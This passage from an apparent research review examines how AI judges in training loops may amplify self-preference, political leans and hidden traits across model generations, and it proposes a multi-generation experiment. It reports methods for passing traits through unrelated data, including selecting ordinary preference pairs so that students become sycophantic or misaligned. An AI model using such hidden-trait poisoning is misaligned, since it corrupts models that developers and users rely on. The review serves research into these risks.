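If judges prefer familiar text, training could strengthen self-preference by making a model's writing more predictable to that model. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. The models' writing became more predictable, and each family's own writing became familiar to it. But when the models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than a percentage point. The data rule out growth of more than about five points, even for the pairs that differed most.

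The same training made the judges more sensitive to length and position. This agrees with the result for moral arguments, where the trained judge changed its verdict more often when the order changed. In both studies, the defects that worsened were the ones that a swap or padding test can detect. However, these were stages in the training of one model, and each family went through them only once.

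*Pride and Prejudice* (Wenda Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported growing self-preference. According to Roe and colleagues' summary, training a model on its own outputs made its text more fluent but increased its preference for its own writing. The paper's subtitle, however, refers to self-refinement, in which a model usually criticises and rewrites an answer several times while its weights stay the same. If the paper used that method, the bias grows within one conversation, and the next model inherits it only if a developer trains on the rewritten answers or the scores. Such training is realistic, since *Constitutional AI* trained on answers that a model had rewritten in this way.

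Preference leakage, a term from Li and colleagues (2025), can also raise the next generation's scores without any change in the judge. Suppose a developer uses one model to write training data on family questions, trains a new chatbot on it, and then uses the same model to compare the new chatbot with the old one. The new chatbot will tend to win partly because its answers resemble the judge's own. The developer sees progress in every generation, while scores from a judge in an unrelated model family might show none. A chain experiment that used one judge for both training and testing would have the same flaw, and its scores would rise even if people saw no change in the answers.

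### Political opinions in the training data

Most evidence about values themselves comes from experiments without a judge. Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on political articles it had written, and its political bias grew. Roe and colleagues, who cite that result, found that training by imitation caused little growth in the trait they studied in newer and larger models. The two experiments differ in model, trait and training text, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

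Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined the training of individual models in more detail. They took American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans, or graduates and people with at most a high-school education. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three open models on these sets, using supervised training alone or following it with DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), or both.

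Amplification is how far a model's lean exceeds the lean in its training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model gives the Democratic answer on 84% of the questions where it matches either group, amplification is 14 percentage points. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
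|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Supervised, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Supervised, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Models leaned further than their data in 44 of the 45 combinations on questions that the training covered, and less than their data in 43 of 45 on other questions. So a model trained on lopsided opinions about taxes would tend to exaggerate them on taxes and carry over a weaker version to questions about schools. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their lean on covered questions stayed close to the lean in the data.

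Some of the amplification may come from how Liu and colleagues scored the answers, because they counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60–40 mixture exactly would be scored as giving the majority's answer every time, and so would look completely one-sided. The judge that always picks the reply most people prefer is similar. Across the mixtures in the table, a model that had learned each mixture exactly would average +25.

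Liu and colleagues answer that amplification remains, though smaller, when they compare full probability distributions. That check has a similar weakness, because Democrats and Republicans often gave nearly the same spread of answers. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, and 60% of the training answers say yes. A model that says yes with a probability of 60% has reproduced its data perfectly, but it gets the highest possible score for agreeing with Democrats because it is further from the Republicans than the Democrats are.

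There is better evidence that preference training makes a model more one-sided. When the training data was evenly split, the models' confidence on individual questions was below 0.25 after supervised training and about 0.7 after DPO, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

A political lean was also harder to remove by training on preferences than by training on answers. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised training on a roughly balanced set returned all of them to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. When GRPO followed DPO, four of the 11 did not reach the middle with any mixture of answers. The mathematical models predicted a similar contrast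 between human answers and human verdicts.

The experiment followed one model through its training stages, and the preferred answers came from surveys. In a loop with an AI judge, each model would instead be trained on the verdicts of the previous one. If a judge picked paid help in 70% of comparisons, the next model, trained on those verdicts by DPO, might recommend it in 85% of its answers. That preference would compound only if the new model also judged more one-sidedly than its predecessor. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because none of their models acted as judges.

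### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Removing value questions from the training data may not stop a value from spreading. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this with an effect they call subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method and outlines its steps. Researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and have it generate sequences of numbers, which they filter and use to train a student model. The student becomes more likely to name the same animal, although it was trained only on numbers. The effect was stronger when teacher and student had the same architecture.

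A judge usually passes on much less information than a teacher, since each verdict only records which of two answers won. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether that is enough to transmit a preference. A neutral student model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A separate copy of the same model acted as the judge, with instructions saying that it loved a certain animal. The researchers marked one sequence as chosen and another as rejected, then trained the student on the pairs. The student's preference for the animal generally rose compared with a control, and it fell when the researchers swapped the labels.

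In a second round, the trained student wrote new sequences for the same biased judge. The abstract states that traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but the body of the paper reports this only in some cases. The transfer also varied across animals and was weakest for pandas.

In this experiment, the researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became when the judge's instructions mentioned the animal, and chose the sequences with the largest and smallest increases. This extracts the judge's preference far more efficiently than the usual method of asking for a written verdict on which sequence is better. Magistrali and colleagues also tried judges that write out their choices, but describe those trials as preliminary. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to the numerical scores that a judge gives in reinforcement learning.

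Transfer through preference data does not always require related models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from an existing, ordinary preference dataset. Training on these pairs made several different student models sycophantic or misaligned. The paper also offers a partial defence, which searches for a prompt that would explain the hidden pattern in the data. An AI auditor then reads the prompt and predicts how a model trained on the data would change.

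Political values can spread this way too. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite political sympathies answer 5,000 questions from a test of commonsense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on these teachers' answers. In every combination, the students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, even on survey questions that neither teacher had been trained on. Transfer was weakest to the Qwen student.

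For AI feedback, this means that a developer can't keep a judge's values from reaching the trained model by using the judge only on recipes and mathematics. The experiments don't show that the transferred values will grow over successive generations. Apart from the second round with the number sequences, they stop after one student, and if the values weakened a little with each transfer, they would eventually fade.

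### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured an AI judge's moral or cultural preferences over several generations of models that it helps train, although one may have been overlooked. The methods needed for such an experiment already exist.

Researchers could start with a model that has a mild, known lean, such as recommending paid help 55% of the time. In every generation, they would record how often the model recommends paid help when it answers and how often it picks that advice when it judges. The model should judge the same pairs of replies in every generation, with each pair shown in both orders. Several writers should each argue both sides, as in the proposed test of self-preference. Some topics should stay out of the training data, because Liu and colleagues found very different results on questions the training data covered and questions it didn't.

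In some chains, the original model would judge every round; in others, the latest model would; and in control chains, a coin toss would pick the winner. Without the control, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change came from the verdicts or from repeated training. Each kind of judge would need one set of chains that builds on the previous model and one that restarts from the original. Further chains could add human answers or human votes, to test whether the answers do more than the votes to stop the growth.

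Choosing the judge's value deliberately would make the cause clearer still. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does this for one round of training. For each of several values, the researchers had Claude Opus write two scoring rubrics, one putting the value first and the other putting its opposite first, then trained a model on each. A separate grader that saw neither rubric compared the two models for sycophancy. Some of the rubrics defined an apparently harmless value partly as agreeing with people. Because the researchers picked values that were likely to show the effect, the design tests whether the effect can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. For the daughter's question, one rubric would favour duty and the other independence.

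The chains would have to be long because early growth in the lean would be hard to detect. If the lean grew as in the worked case where the latest model judges and keeps its weights, it would rise only from 55% to 57% in the first round. With 5,000 independent comparisons per generation, that two-point difference is just twice its standard error. After four rounds the lean would be 73%, and 400 comparisons per generation would be more than enough to detect the change. Each chain would also need to be repeated several times, with a newly trained first model each time, because most of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw under supervised training vanished when they did this.

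With votes on the same pairs from people in two countries, the researchers could also see whether each generation's choices moved towards one country's split of opinion and away from the other's. If a judge became more one-sided, they could see whether it was following a majority or moving away from opinion in both countries.

None of this requires a very large model. The tournament of moral arguments used one with about 8 billion parameters, and Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models on a university budget. Results from small models might not carry over to the judges behind commercial chatbots. But if the companies that own those judges have kept earlier versions, they could show each version the same pairs and see which way the choices have moved, without any new training.
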